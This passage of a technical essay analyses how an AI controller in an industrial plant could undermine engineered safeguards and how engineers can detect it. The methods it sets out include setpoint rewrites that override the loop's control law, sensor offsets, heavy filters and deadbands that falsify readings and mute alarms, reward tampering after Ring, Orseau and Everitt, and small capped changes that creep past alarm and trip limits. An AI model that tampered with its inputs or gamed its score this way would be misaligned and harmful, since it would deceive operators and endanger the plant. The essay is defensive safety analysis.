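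The integral term extends this reach over time. If the setpoint is 155 °C and the temperature stays at 150 °C, the integral term adds 1 point a minute. After ten minutes the valve is 20 points further open. Normally the extra steam warms the reactor and shrinks the error well before then.

The authority also depends on the temperature. At 154 °C, the band allows anything from 18 points of closing to 2 points of opening, measured from the position the integral is holding. At 157 °C, it allows only closing, by 4 to 24 points, and the integral falls as well. An AI controller that followed the last row of the table would reach the top of the band at a reading of 152.5 °C, where the formula gives a setpoint of 155 °C. It could keep pushing the temperature up towards 155 °C, but above that the error would change sign and the loop would begin to counteract the rise. The band thus limits where the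 temperature can settle, as long as the band itself does not move. The temperature could still overshoot on the way, because the integral may have built up beforehand.

The narrower the band is relative to the disturbances, the more of the original control law remains. With a band of 149.5 to 150.5 °C, the AI controller can immediately correct by at most 1 point in either direction. If a drop in steam pressure requires a 6-point correction, the inner loop supplies nearly all of it according to its own tuning.

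A rate limit on the setpoint lets the AI controller cancel the loop's response to slow disturbances, but only part of its response to fast ones. Suppose the setpoint may move by at most 0.5 °C a minute. Through the proportional term, the AI controller can then shift the valve by at most 1 point a minute. If the reactor cools by 2 °C in a minute, the loop opens the valve by about 4 points, and the AI controller can offset only a quarter of that. If the temperature drifts by 0.2 °C a minute, the setpoint can keep pace and cancel the loop's response entirely.

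### Separation of speeds

Engineers who design cascades already have a rule of thumb for how fast an outer controller may act, based on closed-loop time constants. A simple loop, like a filter, completes 63% of a change in one time constant and 98% in four. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) recommends that the outer loop's time constant be at least 4 times the inner loop's, and preferably 10 times. At a ratio of about 3 or less, the loops begin to interact and resonate.

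The figure of 4 also comes out of a short calculation. With both loops approximated as first-order systems with time constants τ₁ (outer) and τ₂ (inner), the behaviour of the cascade depends on the roots of

τ₁τ₂ · s² + τ₁ · s + 1 = 0

The cascade does not oscillate if the roots are real, which requires τ₁² ≥ 4τ₁τ₂, or τ₁/τ₂ ≥ 4. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives a similar range of 3 to 10 for this ratio, and *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) gives at least 5.

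Suppose the reactor's temperature loop settles two minutes after a setpoint change, which gives a time constant of about 30 seconds. If an AI controller writes a new setpoint every 15 minutes, or 30 time constants, the loop reaches each one with about 13 minutes to spare. During those 13 minutes, it corrects every disturbance using its own control law. If the AI controller writes every second, the temperature covers only 3% of the distance to one setpoint before the next arrives, and the loop may never approach any of them.

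A setpoint undermines the inner rule when it reacts to the measurement about as fast as the loop does, so the interval between writes is still only a rough guide. In an ordinary cascade, the outer controller may well also write every second, but its designers have tuned it so that the setpoint changes slowly. A computer that rewrites 150 °C every second changes nothing. One that steps through a heating schedule fixed the night before does not cancel the loop's response to disturbances, because its setpoints do not depend on the temperature.

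The separation can also shrink without any change to the setpoint writer. Skogestad warns that a lower process gain slows the inner loop and so reduces the ratio, and a lower controller gain should do the same. If someone cuts the reactor's gain from 2 to 1, the inner time constant rises from 30 seconds to roughly a minute. With an outer time constant of two minutes, the ratio then falls from 4 to 2, which is in the range where cascades resonate.

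Some stability proofs also require setpoints to change slowly. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) studied an aircraft controller that looks up its gains from speed and altitude and adds an adaptive correction. They proved that every signal in the loop stays bounded if, among other conditions, the commanded speed and altitude vary slowly enough.

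### The setpoint as a goal

In machine learning terms, an ordinary setpoint can also be described as the goal given to a goal-conditioned policy. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines this as a single policy that can reach many target states because the target is one of its inputs. A PI temperature loop fits the definition, with the temperature and the running integral as its state and the valve position as its action. On this reading, changing the setpoint from 150 to 152 °C selects one behaviour from a family that engineers fixed when they chose the gain and the integral time.

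A goal does not fully determine behaviour, however. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) compares agents rewarded for every visit to a goal, for being there at an exact time, or for arriving within a time window. It proves that the best policy can differ among the three, even with the same environment and goal. In one example, an agent can cross a river by a jump that succeeds only 8% of the time or by a slower bridge, and the better choice depends on whether speed or reliability matters more. In a PI loop, the gain and integral time settle this kind of trade-off, which is a reason to treat the setpoint as an input and the gain as part of the policy, even though both are stored numbers.

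A controller built on a language model shows the same division. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, had GPT-4o operate the heater and fan of a small physical greenhouse. Their prompt was a fixed text with a slot for the target temperature, so changing the target changed only the goal. They also tried a different text that put low fan use ahead of accuracy. With that text, the versions that could test actions on a predictive model ran the fan less and tracked a falling target less closely. Rewriting the text could therefore change the controller's behaviour even when the target stayed the same.

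If any of the three kinds of agent that Modirshanechi and colleagues discuss performs well, its future path is highly sensitive to the goal it receives. This gives a useful test of whether a setpoint is a goal. If the reactor is given a setpoint of 152 °C and goes to 152 °C, the setpoint is acting as a goal. It is not acting as one if an AI controller overwrites it with the current temperature every second. The plant's log would then show the setpoint and measurement in perfect agreement, but only because the temperature was determining the setpoint.

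### Reference governors

A reference governor is a standard device that control engineers use to supervise setpoints. It sits between the source of the setpoint and the control loop, and changes a requested setpoint only when passing it on unchanged could violate a constraint. *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* (2021) describes the governor as a safety supervisor for setpoints from a human operator or a higher-level planner, so an AI controller would be just another source of setpoints.

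Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*, survey the method. At each step the simplest version applies

v(t) = v(t−1) + κ · [ r(t) − v(t−1) ]

where r is now the requested setpoint, v is the setpoint that the loop receives, and κ lies between 0 and 1. The governor uses a model to predict what would happen if v never changed again, and chooses the largest κ for which the prediction satisfies every constraint. With κ = 1 the request goes through, and with κ = 0 the previous setpoint stays.

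Suppose the reactor temperature must not exceed 156 °C and the loop overshoots every step by half the step's size. The temperature has settled at 150 °C, and the AI controller requests 155 °C. The full step would peak at 157.5 °C, so the governor sets κ = 0.8 and passes on 154 °C, which peaks at exactly 156 °C. Once the temperature has settled at 154 °C, the remaining step of 1 °C would peak at 155.5 °C, so the governor allows it.

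If the loop is stable, the model is right and the plant starts from a known safe setpoint, the constraints hold at every later step, because the governor can always keep the previous setpoint, which has already passed the test. Garone and colleagues also report that if the request stays constant and lies safely inside the constraints, the applied setpoint reaches it in finite time. The basic version assumes no disturbances, but extensions handle those of known maximum size. The computation can be light enough for a production microcontroller, on which one fuel cell governor needed 1.3 milliseconds per update.

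This guarantee suits a plant where written values persist. Any setpoint the governor has passed could stay in force indefinitely, so an AI controller that crashed immediately after a write would leave the reactor within its limits. But the governor does not protect the control law, only the constraints. An AI controller could still freeze the valve or imitate a gain of 4 while the temperature was well away from 156 °C, because no single setpoint would threaten a constraint.

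The guarantee also depends on the gain, because the governor's model describes the plant and the inner controller together. If someone raises the gain and the overshoot grows from 50% to 70%, the 154 °C setpoint that the governor allowed produces a peak of 156.8 °C. In a related device, the parameter governor, Kolmanovsky and Sun apply the same test to the loop's parameters, including its gain, and choose values that would satisfy the constraints if they stayed constant.

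### Which setpoint writes replace the control law

A setpoint write selects among known behaviours if the value lies in a range that engineers have checked and the loop has time to follow it. By the cascade rule, the setpoint should change on a time scale at least 4 times as long as the loop's own, and preferably 10 times. For the quick reactor, that is two to five minutes. An AI controller that works this slowly may still be following a new and untested strategy from hour to hour, but it has taken over the job of the operator or the outer controller, and the inner loop's control law is unchanged. Schedules fixed in advance also select among known behaviours if they move slowly enough for the loop to follow.

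Rewriting a setpoint replaces the inner control law when the setpoint responds to current measurements about as fast as the loop does, and the band and rate limit are wide enough for those responses to matter. The AI controller's policy need not have changed by the formal definition, since one fixed rule may have produced every write. But the rule that engineers reviewed for the valve no longer determines what the valve does. This replacement lasts only while the controller keeps rewriting the setpoint, whereas a gain change persists after a single write.

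Between these cases, the effective gain is a usable measure. If engineers have accepted gains from 1.5 to 3 on the reactor, where the stored gain K is 2, the effective gain K · (1 − a) stays in that range for values of a between −0.5 and 0.25. An AI controller that lowers the setpoint by 0.3 °C for each degree of excess temperature has an effective gain of 2.6, which is within the accepted range, while one that lowers it by a full degree has a gain of 4, which is above it.

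Estimating a from the plant's ordinary log is risky, because the setpoint and the temperature influence each other. Åström shows that, in a related problem, trying to identify a process from data recorded under feedback can return the inverse of the controller instead. It is safer to feed the AI controller altered temperature readings offline and record the setpoints it would have written.

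## Theory of measurement: sensor range, offset, filter and deadband changes

The setpoint band and the reference governor both depend on the temperature reading, which may differ from the temperature itself. If someone changes how the control system turns the sensor's signal into a reading, these limits, the loop and its alarms all continue to operate, but with the wrong reading.

### Offset

Let T be the reactor's true temperature and b the error in the reading, so that the reading is y = T + b. The PI formula then works with the error

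e = r − y = (r − b) − T

A loop with setpoint r and a reading error b behaves exactly like a loop with a perfect sensor and a setpoint of r − b. For example, if the setpoint is r = 150 °C and the AI controller writes an offset that makes the reading 5 °C low (b = −5 °C), the loop holds the reactor at 155 °C while the screen and the log show 150 °C.

The log looks normal because the integral term removes any steady gap between the reading and the setpoint, whether or not the reading is right. But when the offset is written, the reading drops at once to 145 °C and the proportional term opens the steam valve by 10 points, so the log shows a sudden fall and a recovery, much as if cold feed had entered the reactor. If the same offset were written in steps of 0.1 °C, each step would open the valve by only 0.2 points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise.

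For everything except the loop, an offset differs from a setpoint change:

| | Before | Setpoint raised to 155 °C | Reading made 5 °C low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature shown | 150 °C | 155 °C | 150 °C |
| True temperature held | 150 °C | 155 °C | 155 °C |
| True temperature at the high alarm | 160 °C | 160 °C | 165 °C |
| True temperature at a trip on the same signal | 170 °C | 170 °C | 175 °C |
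| True temperature at a trip with its own sensor | 170 °C | 170 °C | 170 °C |
| True temperature at the top of the setpoint band | 155 °C | 155 °C | 160 °C |

If the trip has its own sensor, the operator's margin between alarm and trip shrinks from ten degrees to five. A reference governor that should keep the reactor below 156 °C would now allow 161 °C. One offset write thus has the same effect as changing the setpoint, the setpoint band, the alarm limit and possibly the trip threshold, though their stored values stay the same. An AI controller that reads the same signal has also changed its own perception, so this is functional self-modification, even though the loop alone would respond the same way to an ordinary setpoint change.

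### Range

Many transmitters send their measurement as an electric current, with 4 milliamps (mA) for the bottom of the range and 20 mA for the top. The control system has its own copy of the range, which it uses to turn the current back into a temperature. Suppose both copies are 0–200 °C, and someone changes the transmitter to 0–250 °C without changing the control system. At a true 150 °C,

current = 4 + 16 · (150/250) = 13.6 mA

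reading = 200 · (13.6 − 4)/16 = 120 °C

The loop now has an error of 30 °C and opens the steam valve. Since the reading is 0.8 times the true temperature, it would reach the setpoint only when the true temperature is 187.5 °C. A trip with its own sensor would shut off the steam at 170 °C, when the screen would show 136 °C and the high alarm would not have sounded. A trip on the same signal would not act until the true temperature reached 212.5 °C, so the loop could settle at 187.5 °C without an alarm or a trip.

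This kind of error can occur without AI. *3051 Pressure Transmitter range changed randomly*, a post by Matt on a forum for users of Emerson equipment, describes a transmitter whose upper range value changed overnight from 1,000 to 315.7 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The pressure was about 300 psig, and the transmitter's display showed it correctly. Its output of 19.1 mA was also correct for the new range, but on the control system's 0–1,000 psig scale that current corresponds to about 944 psig. When the fault recurred, a diagnostic alert pointed to a stuck adjustment button. Another user recommended using the transmitter's physical security switch, which blocks all changes.

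### Filter

A first-order filter moves the reading towards the true temperature at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

τ · dy/dt = T − y

Here τ is the time constant. If the true temperature rises at a steady rate a, the reading eventually rises at the same rate, so dy/dt = a and the gap is

T − y = a · τ

With a rise of 2 °C per minute and a time constant of 3 minutes, the gap between the actual temperature and the lower reading gradually approaches 6 °C. Godfrey, in *Dynamic Performance Characteristics*, and Alaa (2025), in *Transient Response and Steady-State Response*, derive the gap for any steady rise as a · τ · (1 − e^(−t/τ)), where a is the rate of rise, τ is the time constant and t is the time since the rise began. In the reactor, the gap is 3.8 °C after three minutes and 5.7 °C after nine.

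Suppose the steam valve sticks open and the reactor warms from 150 °C at that rate. A trip with its own sensor acts after 10 minutes. Without the filter, the alarm sounds after 5 minutes, which leaves the operator 5 minutes before the trip. With the filter, it sounds after about 7.8 minutes, at a true temperature of nearly 166 °C, which leaves just over 2 minutes.

Filters also make oscillations look smaller. Godfrey gives the ratio of the displayed swing to the true one as 1/√(1 + ω²τ²), where ω is 2π divided by the period. For a 6-minute period, the ratio is 0.30. If the reactor temperature swings by 12 °C either way, it peaks at 162 °C, above the alarm limit, while the reading peaks at 153.6 °C. The filter's error fades to zero when the temperature is held constant, so a calibration check under those conditions would not reveal it.

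In an interview with Control Global, the instrumentation trainer Mike Glass recalled a technician on an offshore platform who raised a level transmitter's filter time to its maximum of 60 seconds to stop alarms caused by liquid sloshing in a separator vessel in heavy seas. The level still reached dangerous highs and lows, but the safety system received a smooth signal and produced no alarms or trips. Glass had seen the same thing at several facilities. Too little filtering also does harm, because noise then causes nuisance alarms and trips and wears out valves.

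Control Global's *Measurement Attenuation and Deception Tips* (2014) describes an engineer who made the measurement's time constant by far the largest in the loop and plotted only the filtered reading. The plotted variation shrank so much that the engineer's company almost kept the method secret as a competitive advantage. An AI controller that earns a better score for a smoother trend would have a reason to make the same change, even though the real process may be getting worse. According to the textbook chapter *Transmitter Damping Adjustments*, a heavy filter can make an aggressively tuned loop overshoot or oscillate without the instability appearing on the trend.

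### Deadbands and delays

With a deadband of 15 °C, the reactor's 160 °C alarm clears only below 145 °C, so once it sounds, it stays on in normal operation and cannot sound again. A practice question in the International Society of Automation's *AutoQuiz* has almost the same numbers, with a normal pressure of 50 psig, an alarm at 60 psig and a range of 0–100 psig. A deadband of 10% is wrong because the alarm would not clear until the pressure dropped below 50 psig. The right answer is 2%, which is just above the noise.

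Deadbands reduce repeating alarms, which Musa, in *Why Should I Use an Alarm Deadband*, estimates may make up around half of all alarm announcements in a typical plant. Musa quotes an industry recommendation of 1% of range for temperature deadbands, which is 2 °C on the reactor's 0–200 °C scale. But an AI controller that minimises the number of alarms would choose 15 °C, since an alarm that never clears counts only once. One remedy is a re-alarm time. The OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of a standard for exchanging plant data, describes alarms that return to an unacknowledged state after staying active for a set period, as if they had just occurred.

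An on-delay postpones the first alarm. The reading must stay above the limit for the whole delay before the alarm sounds. In the 6-minute swing described above, an unfiltered reading is above 160 °C for about 67 seconds per cycle, so an on-delay of 2 minutes would silence the alarm altogether. (A 60-second delay and a 0.4 ft offset both figured in the failure of the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri in 2005.)

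A reporting deadband affects the programs that receive readings over the network, which may include the AI controller, the operator's display and the plant's log. Under the OPC Foundation's *DataChangeFilter*, the server sends a new value only if it differs from the last one it queued by more than the deadband. With a deadband of 2 °C and a last reported value of 150 °C, the reactor can drift between 148 and 152 °C without an update. If the temperature drifted steadily in one direction at 0.1 °C per minute, the AI controller would see a flat line for 20 minutes and then a jump. The inner loop, which reads the sensor directly, would respond throughout.

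The deadband may depend on the range. The OPC Foundation's *PercentDeadband* defines it as a percentage of the configured range, so a 1% deadband grows from 2 to 2.5 °C when someone widens that range from 0–200 to 0–250 °C. Even a range change that is correct at both ends then hides more slow movement.

### Agents that alter their own inputs

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced the delusion box that Hibbard later discussed. They split an idealised agent's action into two parts:

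aₜ = (dₜ, aₜᵉ)

The first part is a program for the box, which sits between the world and the agent and turns each true observation into the one the agent receives. The second part acts on the world as usual. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would use the box.

A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward contained in its observations, programs the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. If P is its confidence that the box exists and r̄ is the average reward it could earn honestly, using the box is worth more than P, and not using it is worth less than P · r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

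P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the honest average is 0.95, this requires a confidence of about 95%. An AI controller with documented permission to write an offset would know about its box from the start, so it would not need to discover anything.

A goal-seeking agent uses the box to produce observations in which it has reached its goal, and a prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids using it constantly, because the output of its own program cannot teach it about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that this exception holds only if the box cannot generate truly random observations. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and do not claim full proofs for all of them.

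A reactor controller whose only objective is a reading of 150 °C has little reason to alter that reading with a delusion box, because the loop already delivers it. The controller gains an incentive when the reading conflicts with another objective. If it earns points for output, loses points for readings above 152 °C, and a hotter reactor makes more product, then an offset of −5 °C lets it run at a true 155 °C without the penalty.

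*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this incentive is weaker when an agent and its reward function share one observation, because an agent that falsifies the observation loses information it needs. That loss does not occur when the two use different observations, as they would if an AI controller had a private temperature feed but was scored on the control system's reading.

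*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies a less obvious form of the problem, in which the agent does not know what its designers want and treats the rewards it receives as evidence. The paper's example involves chess, but the same numbers can be applied to the reactor. Suppose the AI controller thinks it two-thirds likely that its designers rate running at 155 °C as −1 and one-third likely that they rate it as +1, while 150 °C scores 0 either way. Under these beliefs, the expected value of 155 °C is −1/3, so the controller should stay at 150 °C. But if it can rig the score signal to show +1, it predicts that after running at 155 °C it will see a +1 and conclude that its designers wanted 155 °C, so it values the plan at 1.

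Everitt and Hutter's remedy allows an action only if the predicted probability of each reward signal matches the predicted probability that the designers' true rating would produce that signal. Under the rigged plan, the controller assigns probability 1 to receiving a +1 but only one-third to the designers awarding it, so the rule excludes the plan. In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward, while the restricted agent's permitted actions usually led only to states with an unfalsified signal. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, so it is far from covering a controller that runs for months.

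Hibbard had proposed a different remedy in 2012, computing the score from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations. If a reactor controller of this kind wrote an offset of −5 °C, its model would include the offset, so a reading of 150 °C would mean 155 °C and the write would gain it nothing. Hibbard demonstrated this with two examples but did not prove it for a general class of agents. The remedy also depends on the model's accuracy, and the later note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent with a poor model has much simpler ways to fail.

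### When a correction is right

An offset of −5 °C and the range mismatch described earlier are both simple programs for a delusion box: d(T) = T − 5 and d(T) = 0.8 · T. The analogy is imperfect because Ring and Orseau's box starts by passing on the truth, so any change makes the observation worse, while real sensors drift. If an ageing sensor reads 5 °C high, the loop holds the reactor at 145 °C when the reading is 150 °C, and an offset of −5 °C corrects the error. The same offset can therefore be a falsification or a repair, and the record of writes looks the same in both cases.

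A good correction requires information from outside the signal. Everitt and Hutter mention a theorem from information theory that modifying a signal can never make it more informative. A technician calibrating a sensor gets outside information by comparing the sensor with a known reference. The textbook chapter *LRV and URV Settings, Digital Trim (Digital Transmitters)* gives the example of a worn pressure sensor that registers 96 PSI when the true pressure is 100. The transmitter sends 19.36 mA, the correct current for 96 PSI, so only a test with a known pressure reveals the error. The proper repair is to adjust the sensor's trim, which corrects the conversion of the raw signal. Some technicians change the range values instead, which can correct the current but leaves the transmitter's digital reading wrong.

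*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* says that an agent tampers with its input if it changes the relation between the world and the observation beyond the "intended range of variation", which leaves room for calibration. For a plant, engineers would have to write that range down, for example as corrections of up to 1 °C that a reference test supports. If an AI controller chose an offset because it improved the controller's score, the change would then be outside the range, even if the offset were small.

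### Cross-checks

A second temperature sensor is the simplest check. If both sensors are accurate to 0.5 °C, their readings should never differ by more than 1 °C, so a 5 °C offset on one of them stands out. A third sensor is needed to tell which one is wrong, and is usually enough. The check works only if the AI controller cannot write to all the sensors, because adding the same offset to each leaves the differences between them unchanged. A lightly filtered copy of the signal provides a similar check on filter changes. Control Global describes a phosphorus furnace where a faster pressure transmitter made the trend look worse, but the old transmitter, kept for comparison, showed that the real variation had fallen.

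An energy balance can reveal an offset without a second thermometer. Suppose 1 kg of feed per second enters the reactor at 50 °C, each kilogram needs 4 kJ to warm by 1 °C, and heat losses and the heat of reaction are negligible. In steady operation the steam must supply

Q = 4 · (T − 50) kilowatts

At 150 °C this is 400 kW. If the reading is 150 °C but the steam is supplying 420 kW, the formula gives a true temperature of 155 °C. The temperature log still looks normal, but the steam log shows 5% more heat than expected. A 2% error in the steam measurement shifts the estimate by about 2 °C, so this balance would catch the 5 °C offset but could easily miss one of 1 °C.

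Nuclear plants similarly calculate a reactor's thermal power from the flow of feedwater and the heat it absorbs, so if the flow reads low, the calculated power is low too. Nuclear Engineering International reports that flow readings that are too high can reduce a plant's output by 0.5 to 3.0%, often unnoticed, and that ultrasonic meters, chemical tracers or a careful review of other plant data can detect these errors. Correcting them recovers the lost output.

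Operators at the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois used ultrasonic meters to correct their ordinary flow measurements, but the correction was wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) describes abnormal signals from some of the meters and, at Byron 1, a discrepancy between the total feedwater flow and the sum of the flows in the four lines. According to an NRC event notice, Byron 1 may have been running 1.5% above its licensed power. The operators cut power and went back to the uncorrected readings.

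An earlier cross-check had failed to catch the error. According to slides by the plants' owner, Exelon, staff noticed that Byron 1 and Braidwood 1 were reaching different power levels, and a review in February 2002 led them to set the correction factor to zero. They reinstated it after an evaluation of how much fuel the reactors had burned. In 2014, as World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves US plant uprates* reports, the regulator allowed the same two plants 1.6% more power based on more accurate feedwater measurements, so the idea of correcting the flow had been sound.

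A material balance compares what flows into a vessel with what flows out. Operators at BP's Texas City refinery had the figures for one on the morning of the explosion there in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a tower 170 feet tall whose level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues add in *Texas City Refinery explosion* (2020) that nobody had calibrated the transmitter for the density of the liquid. At 11:50 a.m. it showed 88% and falling, when the liquid was 98 feet deep. The separate high-level alarm had failed to sound during the night, and the glass for checking the level by eye had been unreadable for years. But at 10:10 the instruments had shown 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, a gain of about 660 barrels an hour. Even the 4,100 was an error,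 since the outlet valve was shut.

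## Theory of accumulation: many small changes, each within its limit

Creep is a large total change made of many small ones, each within its permitted step. Even if a plant caps the size of each write and an AI controller always obeys the cap, the controller can move any stored number far from where engineers left it. Fifty offsets of 0.1 °C pass for noise in a log, where a single offset of 5 °C would stand out.

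### How quickly small steps add up

If each write raises a value by a fraction p of its current size, n writes multiply it by (1 + p)ⁿ. The value doubles when

n = ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

With 1% steps this gives 69.7, so the value doubles by the seventieth write. At one write an hour, the limit on how fast the reactor's setpoint may move would rise from 0.5 to 1 °C a minute within three days.

Repeated gain increases can cause trouble sooner. A loop's gain margin is the factor by which its gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. If the margin is 2 and each write raises the gain by 5%, the gain reaches 1.98 times its original value after fourteen writes and 2.08 times after the fifteenth, which makes the loop unstable. The reactor has a larger margin, because the relay test put its limit at a gain of about 6.4, or 3.2 times the present 2. With the same 5% steps, its gain would leave the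 accepted range of 1.5 to 3 at the ninth write, and the loop would become unstable at the twenty-fourth.

A percentage is a poor way to limit changes to a temperature setting, because the size of the step depends on the unit. If each write raises the reactor's high alarm by 1%, an alarm that starts at 160 °C passes the 170 °C trip on the seventh write. In a plant that works in Fahrenheit, the first step is 1% of 320 °F, which is 1.8 °C instead of 1.6 °C, and the alarm passes the trip on the sixth write. Equal percentage rises and cuts also don't cancel. Raising a gain by 5% and then cutting it by 5% leaves it at 99.75% of its starting value, so a hundred such pairs reduce the reactor's gain from 2 to 1.56.

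### Caps on the step, the day and the total

Suppose the AI controller can write the reactor's alarm limit once an hour. The highest limit it could reach depends on the kind of cap:

| Cap | After one day | After a week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 °C per write | 164.8 °C | 193.6 °C | 304 °C |
| 1 °C per day | 161 °C | 167 °C | 190 °C |
| 2 °C from a fixed value of 160 °C | 162 °C | 162 °C | 162 °C |

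Under the cap on each write, the alarm limit can pass the trip on the third day. The daily cap only delays this to the eleventh day, but that gives an engineer who compares the limit with 160 °C every week time to find a change of at most 7 °C and reverse it. Comparing it only with the previous week's value can miss the accumulated change, because each week's difference is also at most 7 °C.

Only a cap on distance from a fixed value limits the total change. The natural fixed value is the baseline, the last set of values that people reviewed and approved. If software treats each accepted value as the new baseline, the cap limits only the size of each step. This is how the repeated trim commands of the Boeing 737 MAX could add up.

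Even when caps are measured from a fixed baseline, each one limits only its own quantity. Suppose the reactor's gain and integral time may each move 20% from baseline. Raising the gain from 2 to 2.4 and cutting the integral time from 10 to 8 minutes stays within both caps, but under a constant error of 1 °C the integral term now adds 0.3 points a minute instead of 0.2, an increase of 50%. Similarly, if the alarm limit is raised by 2 °C and an offset makes the reading 2 °C too low, the alarm sounds at a true 164 °C instead of 160 °C. Where quantities interact like this, the cap has to cover their combined effect.

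### How creep arises without intent

Small changes can add up to a large one that nobody intended. Suppose an AI controller raises an alarm limit, initially 160 °C, by 1 °C after every alarm that needed no response, and never lowers it. At first the alarm sounds every two days, and each extra degree makes the wait for the next alarm 50% longer. The waits are then 2, 3 and 4.5 days, and the first five raises take less than four weeks. The tenth comes after about 227 days and brings the alarm limit to 170 °C, the same temperature as the trip.

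This is a ratchet, and people can create one just as software can. At the Taum Sauk reservoir, for example, people raised the protective probes. Each raise of a limit removes an annoyance, and because the raises become rarer, the limit also appears in the log to be settling.

The alarm limit rises faster if the setpoint follows it. Suppose the reactor makes more product when it runs hotter, so an optimiser keeps the setpoint a fixed distance below the alarm limit. Each raise then lets the reactor run 1 °C hotter and the alarm still sounds every second day, so ten raises take 20 days instead of 227. Each new limit becomes the reference for the next, and the permitted setpoint band would stop this feedback only after five raises, when the setpoint reached 155 °C, unless someone had moved the band too.

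Creep can occur even when the changes have no preferred direction. If each write moves a sensor offset by 0.1 °C up or down at random, the typical distance from the start after n writes is 0.1 · √n, or 5 °C after 2,500 writes. A slight preference for one direction produces much more creep in the long run. If 55% of the writes go one way, the offset moves an average of 0.01 °C per write and will be about 25 °C from the start after 2,500 writes.

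### Migration and practical drift

Organisations may move in the same way. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) compared the everyday variation in how people do their jobs to the random motion of molecules in a gas. He argued that managers' pressure to cut costs and workers' search for easier methods give this variation a direction, towards the boundary of acceptable performance.

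He also explained why the people involved may not notice. A hazardous plant has several layers of defence, so a breach of one usually has no visible effect. In the reactor, raising an alarm limit does no obvious harm while the trip works, and bypassing the trip does no obvious harm while operators respond to the alarm. So how close one person is to the boundary depends on what other people have done to the other layers.

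For evidence, Rasmussen cited court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. He traced the Zeebrugge accident to separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passengers, harbours and schedule. The people who made these decisions were each trying to be cost-effective in their own department. All these cases ended in disaster, so they show that migration can precede an accident but not how often it leads to one.

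Rasmussen doubted that wider margins would help much, since people tend to adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while they continue to counter the pressure to cut costs. He preferred to identify the boundary explicitly and make it visible to the people working near it. A fixed baseline partly does this for a stored number, but it marks the value people last approved, which may be some distance from where the danger starts.

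His diagram of the migration has no units. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, proposes a way to measure it in software services. The method records the total displacement from a retained reference separately from the latest change, and it separates movement of the system from movement of the limit. For the reactor, let L be the alarm limit and T the day's highest temperature. The margin is L − T, and it changes by

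Δ(margin) = ΔL − ΔT

If the daily peak rises from 157 to 163 °C and the limit rises with it from 160 to 166 °C, the margin stays at 3 °C, so anyone who watches only the margin will see no change.

Krasnovsky tested the method on a demonstration web service with a limit on the share of attempts that were retries. In two runs this share was 16.67%, against a limit of 50%, but it had just risen in one and fallen in the other. Lowering the limits to 20% cut the calculated distance to the nearest limit from 1.394 to 0.193 (on a logarithmic scale), although the service had not changed. The limits were administrative, and Krasnovsky has not yet established whether crossing them would lead to a failure.

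Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisational behaviour, arrived at a similar idea from a single accident, in which two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. His book *Friendly Fire* attributes the shootdown partly to "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, explains the same shootdown as a lack of adequate control over safety at each level of the organisation. It focuses on what should have kept practice from drifting rather than on how it drifted. The two explanations seem compatible, since a value can creep only where no control holds it, and Rasmussen described risk management as a control task.

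The blog post *fallibility realised is not drift into failure* is more hostile. It objects that "drift" suggests an aimless, slow process and makes hindsight look like wisdom, and it asks why a search for causes that goes back three years should stop there. This is a fair complaint about accident histories, because an investigator who knows the ending can select the decisions that lead to it. It applies less to a stored setting with a dated log and a baseline that people fixed in advance, because an engineer can measure how far the setting has moved before anyone knows whether an accident will follow.

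### Why stable gains can make an unstable loop

A cap on how far the gain can move from its baseline keeps it within a range that engineers have checked, but they may have checked it only with the gain held constant. A loop that is stable at every fixed gain in that range can still become unstable when the gain changes within it.

A playground swing behaves like this. It comes to rest if the child holds any one posture, but a child who shifts posture at the right moments makes it go higher. For a temperature loop, let x be the distance from the setpoint, and suppose the controller uses integral action alone. Then

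x″ + (1/τ) · x′ + b · k · x = 0

where x′ is the speed of the temperature and x″ its acceleration, τ is the time constant with which the process loses heat, b is the valve's effect on the temperature, and k is the integral gain. A weight on a damped spring obeys the same equation, with b · k as the stiffness of the spring. For any constant positive k, the swings die away.

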